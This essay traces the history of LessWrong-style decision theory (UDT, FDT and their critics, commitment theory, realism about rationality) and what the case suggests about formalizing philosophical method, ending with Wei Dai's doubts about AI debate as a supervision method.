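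A person can accept CDT as a criterion of rational action without wanting to build anything that follows it. Suppose an engineer is building a machine that will face two transparent boxes, which a predictor will fill after studying the machine. CDT recommends building one that leaves the thousand dollars, because that causes the predictor to put in the million. Yet CDT also implies that when the machine faces a full box, the rational act is to take both, so the engineer was rational to build a machine that will act irrationally. Similarly, someone who thinks that the right act is the one with the best effects can still advise people to keep their promises without calculating the effects.

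*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on the FairBot results, as calling the disagreement largely semantic, because people differ over what the project of decision theory is and what words like "right" mean. Kollin thought that discussions on LessWrong often went wrong by confusing three questions: whether updatelessness is rationally compelling, whether people should build updateless AI, and whether advanced AI systems will commit themselves to being updateless.

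Dai told Kollin that he wasn't sure he would pay in counterfactual mugging himself, but that he was more certain people should build AIs that would. He attributes the difference to self-regarding values, which a designer can leave out of an AI.

Academics don't agree on what question decision theory should answer either. In *The End of Decision Theory*, Brian Weatherson says the field's purpose is to describe how a certain kind of idealized decider decides, not to tell people how to decide. He thinks this description helps explain the behavior of real people, who often shouldn't imitate the ideal. On that view, the main test of FDT would be neither the advice it gives people nor its merits as a design.

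The distinction removes only some of the conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares offered FDT as an account of rational choice and compared it directly with CDT and EDT, so philosophers who judge it as a criterion are evaluating the claim they made. Academic philosophers, including Gauthier, McClennen, Meacham and Greene, have also judged theories by how well their followers do. Academics therefore know the question that interests alignment researchers, but most of them don't think the answer settles which acts are rational.

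The two sides also wouldn't always build the same machine, because they still disagree about causation. An agent that used CDT to redesign itself would care only about its effects on later predictions and copies. One defender of FDT gave the example of a woman who replaces CDT at age 20 with the successor it recommends, and then has to decide whether to vote along with people who think as she does. She considers similarities that arose in the summer after her birthday, when they all talked about voting, but ignores those that came from having the same teachers in childhood. The defender saw no principled reason to draw the line at her birthday. A causal decision theorist does have one, because changing her procedure at 20 can't affect anything that happened when she was 12.

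### A commitment in place of a theory

Elias Schmied tried to use this distinction to reconcile the two sides. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, he asks readers to suppose that LessWrong has not been doing decision theory. Everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance can be beneficial. He therefore proposes making one general commitment, as early as possible, to always do what it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study how people should force their future selves to be irrational.

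A committed hitchhiker in town still thinks paying the driver is a waste of money, but pays because she has become someone who keeps such commitments. Schmied treats MacAskill's bomb case the same way, and the agent burns to death out of loyalty to his past self. Both agents do what FDT recommends, but a causal decision theorist can accept these results without calling the final act rational.

One reader was disturbed that the essay invited people to make the commitment before thinking it through. Another jokingly wondered whether he had just bound himself to ask for $9 of every $10 in the ultimatum game, since having committed to that would have been good for him. This is a real problem, because two people who both made this commitment would get nothing. Schmied calls the commitment beneficial by definition, but that definition doesn't determine which commitments are good when other people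 are making them too.

Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". He thought the question of what is rational is part of the question of what people should do. He did not want to concede that people should make themselves irrational until someone had ruled out a more elegant account on which they should always be rational. Schmied suggested that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai worried that a compromise made to win people over would leave the concepts more confused in the long run.

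The proposal does isolate what remains in dispute. Even if everyone agrees that binding oneself is valuable, it is still hard to say what an agent that never bound itself should do.

### What the theory takes for granted

Schmied himself doesn't think commitment theory is the final answer, because it avoids cases where the agent has had no time to commit. In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, he imagines an AI that Omega blackmails the moment it comes into existence. Omega demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret, and would not have made the threat if it had predicted a refusal.

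Schmied thinks FDT's supporters need a claim about the nature of reality to explain why this AI should refuse. They might say that other branches of reality exist and refusing protects the AI's counterparts there, that refusing makes the present situation impossible, so that something else happened all along, or that the AI could be an abstract computation that determines what happens in the physical world. He is sympathetic to these ideas, but he thinks most people reject them on first hearing, and that Yudkowsky and Soares confused their readers by presenting FDT as free of metaphysics. He quotes Scott Garrabrant, who has worked with Demski on decision theory, describing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as an attempt to convince philosophers that "I am an algorithm", rather than a physical object.

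The 2020 survey offers a rough test of this explanation. Most decision theorists take two boxes, so if philosophers resist FDT because they don't identify with their algorithms, decision theorists should be unusually likely to reject the view that a person's identity depends on her psychology. But *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 67% of 18 specialists in decision theory favored that view, against 44% of philosophers generally. Asked whether a person would survive having her brain replaced by a digital emulation, 42% of 12 specialists said yes and 8% said she would die.

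The numbers are tiny, and the views are not quite the same. Someone can think she would survive as a program without thinking she is present wherever a similar program runs, and people who hold the psychological view don't usually believe they choose for their twins. Still, given these figures, a simple attachment to the physical body is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

A commenter on Schmied's essay denied that FDT needs any metaphysics, since someone with ordinary beliefs about reality could hold that an action is good if it belongs to the strategy that wins most. Schmied asked in what sense an AI that is already being blackmailed wins by refusing. The commenter answered that one can vary the AI's strategy in a model of the world and see which version leads to the best predicted outcome. This defines winning clearly but gives the AI no reason to care about a model in which nobody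 threatened it. Caring about such possibilities could be a matter of values rather than metaphysics, but Schmied rejects this because he doubts that anyone would care about a possibility without feeling, at some level, that it was real. Dai has guessed that philosophers dislike updatelessness partly because they take self-regarding values for granted.

In reply to Schmied, Dai pointed out that his own first post on UDT had been open about its metaphysics, including the suggestion that every mathematical structure exists. He had not noticed that the FDT paper played this down, even when asked to review a draft. He then questioned why FDT had become better known than UDT. He knew of no strong argument for preferring it and didn't remember one in the published papers. He suspected that its prominence was "more sociopolitical than based on the merits". In his account, FDT had appeared in an academic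 paper, Yudkowsky preferred it, and the early attention drew more. He asked to be corrected if he was wrong, and Schmied said that he too would choose UDT if he had to pick. If Dai is right, FDT's popularity among alignment researchers is also weak evidence about which theory is better.

### Whether philosophers reject FDT because it is wrong

Critics of FDT have a more direct explanation: philosophers looked at the theory and saw that it was false. Schwarz thinks its advice to people already facing blackmail is insane, and many people react the same way to its advice in the bomb case.

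*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* adds a dilemma about what FDT means. Suppose a predictor runs a program similar but not identical to the agent's. Applying FDT requires knowing whether the predictor's output would change if the agent's did. One way to answer is to ask what the agent would expect the predictor to do if she learned her own output. But this turns FDT into updateless EDT, under which she shouldn't smoke in the smoking lesion case if her output is evidence that she has the lesion.

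A supporter might therefore let her count only what she learns about the outputs of other programs, since a lesion isn't a program. Bentham's Bulldog changes the example to block this reply. The lesion is now harmless, but a program checks who has it, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Her decision to smoke is then evidence about a program's output, so under the revised rule she should abstain, even though her choice has no effect on the program. To avoid this result, the supporter needs a non-causal, non-statistical measure of how one program's output depends on another's, and nobody has one.

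The objection that FDT gives no verdict is compatible with the objection that it recommends burning to death. FDT's verdict is clearest when the predictor simulates the agent, as it does in the bomb case. With less exact predictors, the verdict depends on the missing measure.

The fact that most specialists favor two-boxing adds little to these arguments. Causal decision theorists had reasons for two-boxing long before FDT existed, and their rejection of FDT follows from the theory they already held. The views of philosophers not committed to causal decision theory would be better evidence, but few besides Levinstein's are on record.

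The belief that FDT is wrong also can't fully explain why it has so few academic followers. Most specialists think EDT is wrong too, yet philosophers such as Ahmed defend it in print and every introduction to the subject explains it. EDT's central quantity is an ordinary conditional probability, so people who dislike its verdicts can still calculate them, argue about them and prove things about them. Philosophers also dislike some of FDT's verdicts, but outside the clearest cases they can't work out what FDT's verdicts are without first solving the problem of logical counterfactuals.

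## The reasoning moves that produced the advances

The researchers progressed quickly in 2009 and 2010 and slowly afterwards, but they hardly changed how they worked. They kept using the same six ways of reasoning, each of which produced a result in one episode and failed in another.

| Move | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what program to write, not which act is rational | UDT1 (2009): an agent that pays in counterfactual mugging | FDT (2017): critics reply that the best design doesn't settle which act is rational |
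| Make one theory handle many puzzles | UDT1: one rule for Newcomb's problem, the twins and the mugging | The stall (from 2011): no version solves Dai's seven open problems |
| Join ideas that already existed separately | UDT1: updateless choice and the agent as a computation | The stall: UDT and logical induction |
| State the theory precisely enough to fail | Proof-searching agents (2010–2014): the five-and-ten problem comes to light | FDT: the theory takes the graph of dependence as given |
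| Look for cases that break one's own theory | UDT1.1 (2010): two copies with different numbers | The stall: people can't agree whether the population puzzle breaks anything |
| Prove theorems about simplified agents | Proof-searching agents: two FairBots cooperate | The stall: the theorems about trust need very strong premises |

### Writing programs and joining ideas

Much of UDT follows from asking what program an agent's designer should write. She writes it before the coin lands, so she has no observation to update on. She also writes a single program for every place it will run, so whatever she chooses for the agent, she also chooses for Omega's copy of it.

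The designer's question is weaker as an argument for the theory than it was as a way of finding it. A causal decision theorist can agree about what to build and still deny that this settles what the finished machine has most reason to do. The idea also doesn't depend on programming. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* aimed to separate the theory's simple lesson from what it called "AI-noise", and the philosopher Christopher Meacham's version of updateless choice doesn't treat the agent as a program.

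Writing a puzzle as a program can also assume an answer to the question the theory is supposed to settle. An early reader of Dai's post pointed out that his world-programs already assumed which events depended on the agent's output. In Newcomb's problem, for example, whoever writes the program has to decide whether Omega's prediction is a second call to the agent's program or a fixed value that happens to match. The reader agreed that Dai had picked the right program but thought he still had to explain why it was right. Another participant answered that the program was part of the problem statement, and that stating the problem in English would be just as tricky.

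Dai had some of the ideas behind UDT for years before he combined them. In 2002 the programmer Hal Finney wrote that two instances of the same deterministic calculation should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because they are bound to do the same thing. Dai replied that he agreed, but neither of them pursued the idea, and Dai forgot the post until he came across it years later. He already had his own idea about doing without anthropic probabilities, but he lacked a problem that needed both ideas. Counterfactual mugging needed both, because an agent that lacks either one refuses to pay.

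The later attempt to combine UDT with logical induction was harder because the two ideas conflict. A logical inductor becomes reliable only by learning, but an updateless version relies most on its earliest and least reliable beliefs.

### One theory for many puzzles

In 2019 someone asked Dai whether other problems might have served his purposes as well as decision theory. He replied that decision theory seemed more tractable and less prone to endless argument between camps than another question that interested him, how to tell whether a physical system is having a good or a bad experience. He wrote that a decision theory has to solve so many problems at once that "it's easier to detect when clear progress has been made". He added that the lack of clear evidence of progress in recent years could count against this view.

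UDT's early reputation fits his claim. In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai recalled that UDT had looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems elegantly and together: anthropic reasoning, counterfactual mugging, cooperation with a twin and Newcomb's problem. At the time, nobody knew how long the remaining problems would stay open. *Another attempt to explain UDT* covers most of those four with one idea, "You're all your copies at once."

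Solving many puzzles is good evidence for a theory only if each puzzle gives it a separate chance to fail. Some of these puzzles overlap, such as Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* also includes quantum immortality, the idea that a person should expect to survive because some branch of the quantum multiverse always contains a survivor. A commenter objected that this puzzle doesn't call for UDT, because CDT and EDT give the same answer once an agent knows how much it values each branch.

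A theory also shouldn't have parts that its supporters can adjust to get the answer they want. UDT1 had two. One was the mathematical intuition, which a designer could write by hand to produce almost any behavior, as Nesov complained in 2010. The other was the utility function, which can yield either of the rival answers about Sleeping Beauty, depending on how the agent values its copies, so getting one of those answers from UDT1 was not evidence for the theory. UDT's early record was therefore less impressive than it looked, although its answer to the mugging did not depend on such adjustments once people accepted the program that described the problem.

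Dai's caveat counts more against his hope that the field was tractable than against his claim about detecting progress. The list of puzzles that made UDT look good in 2009 also made it easy to see, ten years later, that nobody had a replacement that solved the remaining ones.

### Precision, counterexamples and proofs

Slepnev advised anyone with a new idea in decision theory to ask, "Can I make this idea precise?" He thought Yudkowsky had stopped too soon. Yudkowsky remarked in 2009 that one could write out an agent formally using a self-referential construction from Gödel's work, but he declared the problem solved instead of doing so. Slepnev found that writing out the agent immediately raised the questions of what it does and how to prove it, which led to the research on proof-searching agents. Dai defended Yudkowsky, saying that he wanted to build a safe AI, not to do decision theory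 for its own sake, and had reasonably thought only technical details were left.

FDT has an exact formula but is imprecise about an important input, the graph of what depends on what. One participant in the early discussions had warned that theories of this kind compete only on their informal guidelines for constructing that graph, and that for any set of guidelines someone can find a problem where they fail.

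The search for counterexamples worked best when nobody could dispute the failure. Two copies that both want $20 and get nothing have plainly gone wrong. The population puzzle, in which a few CDT agents do better than the UDT agents around them, is less clear. One commenter on Dai's 2023 post considered it no serious problem for UDT, because an agent always benefits when others wrongly believe that its choice is correlated with theirs. Another thought the puzzle was about group size, because if two groups each choose the strategy that is best for their own members, the smaller group can do better by defecting against the larger one. Dai answered that reversing the numbers does not reverse the result, since a lone UDT agent among CDT agents gains no such advantage. He was troubled that a CDT agent in this population does not want to become more like a UDT agent, which removes a major argument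 for UDT.

The theorems are the most secure results, but the simplifications that made them provable often removed the question in dispute. FairBot never compares payoffs, so its success doesn't show how an agent should weigh its options. Slepnev's agent can use a halting oracle to check whether any statement is provable, so it avoids the problem of reasoning with limited computing power, which later turned out to be one of the main difficulties.

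### Other explanations for the early success

Earlier academic work makes the group's contribution smaller but doesn't fully explain it. Tennenholtz had already studied programs that read each other's code. Meacham's theory also gives the updateless answer to counterfactual mugging, but his article came out in 2010, after Nesov and Dai had posted their ideas, so it can't explain how they found that answer. Academic work also doesn't account for the flaw in UDT1 or the five-and-ten problem, which arose from the group's own constructions.

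The writer Douglas Hofstadter had argued well before Yudkowsky that people who reason alike should cooperate. Dai thought Hofstadter had failed to convince people because his argument was about humans, whose reasoning may not be similar enough. Yudkowsky could use the example of machines that know each other's source code, where the assumption of similar reasoning clearly held, and this example persuaded Dai.

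A second suspicion is that a like-minded group agreed too easily. Slepnev wrote that he could have saved months by accepting the assumptions behind Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging instead of disputing them, and he urged newcomers to explore interesting assumptions before judging them. Dai replied that Yudkowsky had made his advance by disputing the assumption that players in a game decide independently of one another. Slepnev also wrote that he was probably drawn to whatever earned the most reputation for the least effort, and that his forum posts had an eager audience while his mathematician friends got no response to their papers. Dai observed that Slepnev was in effect letting the community decide what was interesting.

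Such a group will produce many results within its assumptions but may not examine those assumptions very hard. People close to the group have found shared errors. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) criticizes several common claims about how advanced AIs would bargain and decide. It agrees that smart agents can be expected to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but calls the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident.

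Easy agreement may explain why so few people on the forum questioned paying Omega, but it doesn't explain the other results well. A reader who would refuse to pay can still confirm that UDT1 fails to coordinate its two copies, and a computer can check the theorems about FairBot. The group also argued a good deal. Yudkowsky found UDT1's answer about the red room very hard to accept, and Nesov and McAllister disagreed about whether UDT1 needed repair.

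The simplest explanation is that the early problems were the easy ones. Dai answered Yudkowsky's challenge about the mugging within a month, and he repaired UDT1 by changing one step. The problems hadn't all looked easy, since Yudkowsky had failed to solve the mugging and economists had argued about the absent-minded driver for over a decade. But UDT answered only the easier part of the driver puzzle, which plan to follow, and left open what the driver should believe at an exit. This explanation is probably right, but the moves also deserve some credit, because they helped people separate the part of each puzzle they could solve from the part they couldn't.

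### Why the same moves stopped working

That separation also helps to explain the stall. In 2009 Dai assigned everything he couldn't explain about reasoning under mathematical uncertainty to a subroutine and worked on the rest. A participant in the discussions at the time said that a theory of logical uncertainty was missing, and that it would have to explain how different agents' computations are correlated. A participant in a later exchange concluded that the unsolved problems under discussion, such as counterfactual mugging, coordination games and bargaining, all involved logical uncertainty. By then the researchers had solved most of what they could without working out how the subroutine should reason.

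Researchers also had no agreed answers left to check their theories against. When a proposed definition of a logical counterfactual gives a strange result, some researchers reject the definition and others accept the result. Looking for counterexamples then produces more disputed cases, and adding puzzles rules out every candidate without pointing to a better one.

In the comments on Dai's 2023 post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy disputed that the work had stalled. She argued that progress had continued in learning theory and that it supported the intuition behind UDT, though none of the old attempts to formalize it. In her own approach, infra-Bayesianism, an agent's hypotheses can leave parts of the world unspecified, and the agent plans for the utility it can guarantee. In a game, each of her agents first aims for its best possible payoff, then gradually lowers its demands until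 some coalition can secure what its members ask for. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, identical agents all cooperate. If one agent lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, it may defect while they cooperate. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, they may all defect.

Kosoy had first written that such agents always reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, but she withdrew the claim when she found it was false while working out her reply to Dai. So stating a theory precisely enough to be proved wrong was still producing corrections in 2023. The approach also appears to imply a principle about values that people would find bizarre. One way to accept that principle is to hold that experiences worse than death don't matter, an option Kosoy strongly dislikes. Dai stayed unconvinced, because in his experience an approach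 that looks close to solving a philosophical problem tends to run into a series of new ones.

### Starting from the verdict

Most of these moves require knowing the right answer to a puzzle before the theory gives one. In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that this gets the order of justification wrong. He imagines a clever friend who plays a casino game because it seems obvious that he should. The friend can't work out the odds, so he assigns a high probability to winning and then cites that as his reason to play.

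According to DiGiovanni, decision theorists do much the same when they choose a theory because it recommends cooperating with a twin. The judgment "I should cooperate" is only a claim that there are decisive reasons to cooperate, so any force it has comes from those reasons, and it can't add support of its own. He applies this to his own intuitions. He feels strongly that one should smoke in the smoking lesion case, apparently because choosing isn't a matter of arranging to receive good news. He also feels that one should cooperate with a twin, because the twin is logically certain to do the same, but that sounds a lot like arranging to receive good news. Under FDT, the agent thinks of herself as an algorithm, which removes the conflict. DiGiovanni thinks she would need independent grounds for believing that she is one, and that getting the desired answer about the twin doesn't provide them.

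The practice also appears outside LessWrong. The footnotes of *How to not do decision theory backwards* give examples from the philosopher Rachael Briggs, who wrote in 2010 of cases where one theory "gets things right", and from Levinstein and Soares. Dai had the same standard. He once listed answering a puzzle with "the right solution is X" as a common mistake, because people wanted a theory and an explanation of why it gives the right answers to this and other puzzles. He was asking for more than a verdict, but he still took the right answers as known.

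The usual defence is reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting judgments about cases and general principles to each other until they fit. DiGiovanni quotes a description of the method in which intuitions get "substantive but finite amounts of weight" and the simplicity and appeal of the principles also count. On this view, philosophers don't simply fit a theory to verdicts, because a good enough principle can overturn a verdict.

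DiGiovanni answers that giving a verdict less weight doesn't explain why it should have any. He accepts verdicts as clues that help people find reasons. He would also accept a strong intuition as evidence of good reasons that nobody can yet put into words, if someone showed that such intuitions had a good track record. But people get quick feedback only on reasons that are easy to articulate, and after years of thought about a puzzle, they have already found those reasons.

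DiGiovanni's own method may need cases more than he allows. One principle he finds compelling in itself is that we should prefer an act if it would certainly cause better consequences than the alternative. This is close to MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs, and it implies that a hitchhiker who has reached town should not pay. Some people who found the principle obvious give it up when they see that anyone known to follow it would die in the desert. DiGiovanni could say that they learned of a new reason from the case, while a defender of reflective equilibrium would say that the verdict counted against the principle. Which description is right seems unlikely to change how anyone works.

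The objection is strongest against judging definitions of logical counterfactuals by their verdicts, because people have little other basis for judging them. It is weaker against the early work. Yudkowsky argued for paying in the mugging because an agent expecting many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them. In the case of the two copies, the verdict follows directly from what both copies want.

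### Whether there is a right answer

A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay noted that reflective equilibrium seems to imply that there are no facts about which decision theory is correct, since people start with different intuitions and may reach different conclusions. The commenter thought this view plausible but unlikely, and didn't want the method to assume it. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* defends the view, comparing disputes over decision theories to disputes over the best programming language, which have no single answer, unlike the question of benzene's structure.

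The essay's main argument is that "better" has several exact meanings, which favor different theories. If a miracle overrides an agent's programming at the moment of choice, Omega's prediction needn't match the choice, so taking both boxes pays more. If we instead compare the agents who actually take one box with those who actually take both, the one-boxers are richer. We could also ask which programmers produce more successful agents, or which theory's followers do best. On this view, once someone specifies the question, there is nothing left to debate.

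One reader compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. Cooks, metalworkers and alchemists each had concepts that worked for their own purposes, and chemistry later supplied a far better account, though it might have seemed until then that no account was best overall. The reader took UDT, proof-based UDT and logical induction as signs that decision theory still had such discoveries ahead. Another reader replied that the comparison holds only if the aim is to make useful agents, whereas people who argue about what rationality requires seem to want more than a useful model.

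Dai takes the anti-realist view seriously without endorsing it. The last alternative in his *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* is that there are no facts about what anyone ought to do or value, including facts about what is rational. He suggests that there may be no decision theory that does best in every situation, and no agreed way to say which one wins overall. A commenter there points to a paper by Joar Skalse with a general recipe for taking any decision theory and constructing a problem in which it does worse than some other theory. This is a problem for anyone who defines the correct theory as the one that always wins, but it doesn't show that no theory is correct, since causal decision theorists already accept that rational people sometimes end up poorer.

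There may also be no decision theory with all the properties people expect of a correct one. CDT sometimes recommends that agents stop following it. UDT sometimes recommends an act that is certain to make things worse, such as taking the box with the visible bomb. A commenter on Ben Garfinkel's *Realism and Rationality* expected every attempt to define what people should do to fail in a similar way, and compared this to the discovery that nothing in physics matches the everyday idea of two events happening at the same time. Garfinkel, who studies AI policy, thinks that when two expected properties conflict, it is often more natural to give up one than to conclude that nothing is rational. He would tentatively keep the rule against making things worse, but admits he has little support for this choice beyond his own intuition.

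## What the case suggests about formalizing philosophical method

Dai reached metaphilosophy by asking where each subject he studied came from. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he recalls taking up probability theory at about 20 because it seemed to explain how science works. At about 25 he moved on to decision theory, partly to find out where probability theory came from. He and others made some progress on both subjects but finished neither. At about 35 he noticed that decision theory came from people doing philosophy and wanted to know what they were doing. Ten years later he wrote that he wasn't making much progress on that question by himself.

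### Copying philosophers or understanding them

Dai also wanted AIs to be good at philosophy. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), he argued that an AI powerful enough to shape the far future would need answers to open problems in every major area of philosophy. Its builders could try to solve them all first, but they would have to foresee every problem the AI might meet. Otherwise the AI would have to do philosophy itself, and Dai saw two ways to build one that could. A "black-box" AI uses the minds of human philosophers, and its builders never learn what those philosophers are doing. A "white-box" AI runs an explicit algorithm for doing philosophy, which its builders can write because they understand the subject.

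Dai thought the black-box approach was risky because people can't easily test or debug something they don't understand. Some designs also need superhuman power before they can model the philosophers, so nobody could test them safely. Builders of a white-box AI could start with a weak one and fix its mistakes as they made it stronger. A commenter replied that the black box could consist of emulated human researchers, whom people could test separately from the AI. Dai doubted that accurate emulations would arrive before more dangerous kinds of AI. He called the white-box approach perhaps the most promising, but wasn't optimistic about it. So few people had tried to explain philosophy this way that nobody knew how hard it was, and he saw no clear hints about how to begin.

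After Dai found UDT, he suggested that finding the algorithm people were using to solve such problems might matter more. Yudkowsky thought this got the order wrong. He replied that it was no coincidence that Dai had found a decision theory first, because the other problem was much harder. He suspected that anyone who understood even parts of that problem would find decision theory easy. Events so far have gone as he expected, since Dai has a decision theory with seven open problems but no algorithm for philosophy.

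### Proposing, evaluating and changing

The nearest Dai has come to an explicit account is a rough model in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). It divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- People propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- They evaluate the ones they have.
- Past ideas change a hidden state in each person, and this changes how they propose and evaluate from then on.

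Three episodes from the history of UDT fit the model like this:

| Case | Proposing | Evaluating | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | Nesov invents the case, and Dai combines two older ideas to answer it | Yudkowsky argues for paying, and others disagree | People expect a new theory to explain why an agent should pay |
| Two copies with different numbers | Dai invents the case and a new rule | The payoffs show that UDT1 can leave both copies with nothing | People compare whole policies |
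| Five-and-ten problem | Fallenstein notices the problem, and Slepnev builds an example | Löb's theorem shows that the misleading proof exists | People ask which true conditionals an agent should act on |

The model helps us see which parts of the work people wrote down. Its good fit is not evidence for it, since chemists also propose ideas, evaluate them and learn from the results.

Decision theorists wrote down most of the evaluation. A computer could check the argument from Löb's theorem, and any reader can add up the payoffs for the two copies. The evaluation of counterfactual mugging is less complete. Anyone can confirm that paying is the better policy before the toss, but concluding that an agent should pay after losing takes a judgment that some readers don't share and that can't be reached by further calculation.

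People mostly published their proposals in finished form. Dai's post on the two copies sets out the case and the repair, but not the search that led to them. His September 2009 solution to the absent-minded driver had needed the same repair, but he didn't see the flaw until February 2010. Knowing why he saw it then and not earlier would be very useful to someone trying to automate the discovery.

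Some false starts are still on record because the forum kept its comments. In a comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, one participant imagined two programmers whose AIs would meet in a prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. The participant thought the programmers would defect in such a game themselves, so it seemed their AIs should too, even if this meant adding an exception to their decision theory. To avoid exceptions, the participant suggested that an AI do whatever its creator would have wanted it to do given its input. This rule, which another reader called "pass the buck" decision theory, also handles counterfactual mugging, since a creator would have wanted the AI to pay.

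The changes in people's hidden states are the hardest to recover. In 2002 Dai agreed with Hal Finney's argument for cooperating and then forgot it, yet by 2009 he could build a theory on the same idea. Yudkowsky's influence explains part of the difference, but even Dai can't explain all of it. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), he looked for the traits behind his successes, hoping to reproduce them in other people, and found one part he had trouble understanding.

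Dai used the model to argue that machine learning might fail to capture philosophy. Designers could train a system to evaluate arguments as philosophers do, but the other two parts of the model are harder to learn because there are few examples of good new ideas and nobody can observe the hidden state. Designers could leave those parts out and search for the arguments the system rates highest, but Dai saw no reason to be confident that this would be safe.

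This argument may be too pessimistic about hidden states. A system can learn the effects of something it never observes if it has enough data on what people do as a result. The harder problem is knowing whether it has learned them correctly. A commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against one another and against human reasoning that was not used to build them. Dai replied that the models might all fail on a class of problems nobody had thought of yet. His own theory, UDT1, had already failed in this way. It gave the answers its supporters wanted on the puzzles they knew in 2009, but failed on a puzzle that had not yet been posed.

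### An answer that may always change

Dai also compares philosophy to an unusual kind of computer. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves a problem by writing down the answer and stopping. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a more general machine that can edit what it has written. It solves a problem if it ends up with the right answer after a finite number of edits, even if it never stops running. Someone who knows that it will eventually settle on the right answer still can't tell whether it has done so yet.

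According to Dai, philosophers are in much the same position, because someone may always come up with another argument. In mathematics, a proof normally ends the dispute, perhaps after a few more rounds of finding and fixing mistakes.

UDT's history fits the comparison in one respect. Dai produced UDT1, UDT1.1 and UDT2 within about seventeen months. UDT1 lasted six months before he found the flaw, and its successes had given no sign that it would need to change. The slower years afterwards are equally hard to interpret, because a long period without changes can mean that people have found the answer or that they are stuck. Dai had run out of good ideas for improving the theory, but someone who only counted new versions might conclude that it had settled.

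In other respects the comparison is too generous. Schmidhuber's machine has one answer written down at any time, whereas Dai and Yudkowsky still disagree about conditioning and intervening, and most academic specialists reject both views. The comparison is also reassuring only to someone who already knows that the machine solves the problem. Nobody knows that philosophers will solve decision theory, and if there is no correct decision theory, they could go on revising forever.

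Some results have not needed revision, including that two FairBots cooperate and that UDT1 fails to coordinate its copies. These parts of the work resemble a finished computation, though the larger inquiry continues.

Frequent revision isn't necessarily a fault. A commenter on Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) mentioned the work of Kevin Kelly, who argues that any method of learning from experience has to revise its conclusions several times before it reaches the truth, and that a good method keeps these revisions to a minimum. UDT does fairly well by this standard. UDT1.1 kept the earlier answer to the mugging, and UDT2 mainly changed what an agent does when the coin is a digit of pi. But a group that refuses to give up its favorite verdicts will also revise its conclusions rarely.

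### Starting close enough to the truth

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai used decision theory as his main example of real philosophical progress. People began with no concept of probability, developed expected utility and Bayesian updating, and had recently realized that updating was sometimes a mistake. He pointed out that a machine built to maximize expected utility by updating could never realize this. He was puzzled that humans could, since there was no obvious reason why they would have evolved the ability. Perhaps nearly all minds have it, perhaps it is a side effect of something else, or perhaps humans were lucky.

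By 2019 Dai had a more specific conjecture. Someone asked why researchers shouldn't simply make sure an AI's decision theory had no flaws before trusting the AI to improve itself. Dai answered that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw, and that any definition might itself be flawed. The same worry applies to metaphilosophy, but he guessed that it was less serious there because correct metaphilosophy might have a larger "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which a self-improving agent will arrive at the correct view. He thought that humans clearly don't start inside the basin for decision theory but plausibly do for metaphilosophy.

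A CDT agent builds a successor that still two-boxes whenever the prediction was made before the successor was built, and building further successors doesn't correct this error. People who start out believing in CDT can correct it, because they can question the standard they are using. Dai did this when he stopped assuming that rational agents defect against their twins.

This ability to criticize one's own standard is the best support the case gives the conjecture. The group also found serious flaws in its own theories, which it could not have done just by applying them. Yet finding flaws doesn't show that people are approaching the truth. Dai's example of progress has also become less secure. In 2010 he treated the failure of Bayesian updating as probably an objective truth, but by 2023 he was unsure that UDT was on the right track.

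The strongest evidence against the conjecture is that academic philosophers, who presumably started with much the same reasoning abilities, mostly reached different conclusions. If both groups are in the right basin, at least one is still far from the right answer, and neither can easily tell which. Dai has since emphasized this difficulty himself, writing in 2025 that people readily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are hard to talk out of them, so their eventual views depend on the path they took.

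There may not be a correct metaphilosophy for them to reach, either. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought it plausible that people philosophize however their background and surroundings incline them to, and that no way of doing it is right. Dai said he had considered this possibility too and wished more people would study it. Another reader argued that if no method is correct, people need to decide which methods they endorse before they hand philosophy over to AIs, because the AIs won't discover the answer for them.

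### Whether AI debate can cope with unsettled philosophy

In May 2025, Dai used the state of decision theory as evidence in an argument about how to supervise AIs. He was responding to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which considered AIs whose work is too advanced for people to judge directly. It proposed having a second AI point out flaws in the first one's answers to make them easier for people to judge. Dai worried that such debates would confront the judges with questions unlike any they had met before. He argued that people handle such questions by philosophizing, which is slow, and that AIs might not learn to do it at all.

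Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, broadly shared the concern. He hoped to design debates that would report uncertainty when the questions became too unfamiliar. He also suggested that researchers could formalize part of a subject so that less of it depended on human judgment, though he conceded this might be hard in philosophy.

Dai replied that nobody could quickly become confident that such a formalization was correct. His examples were decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favors the simpler ones. Both had looked good at first but turned out to have flaws.

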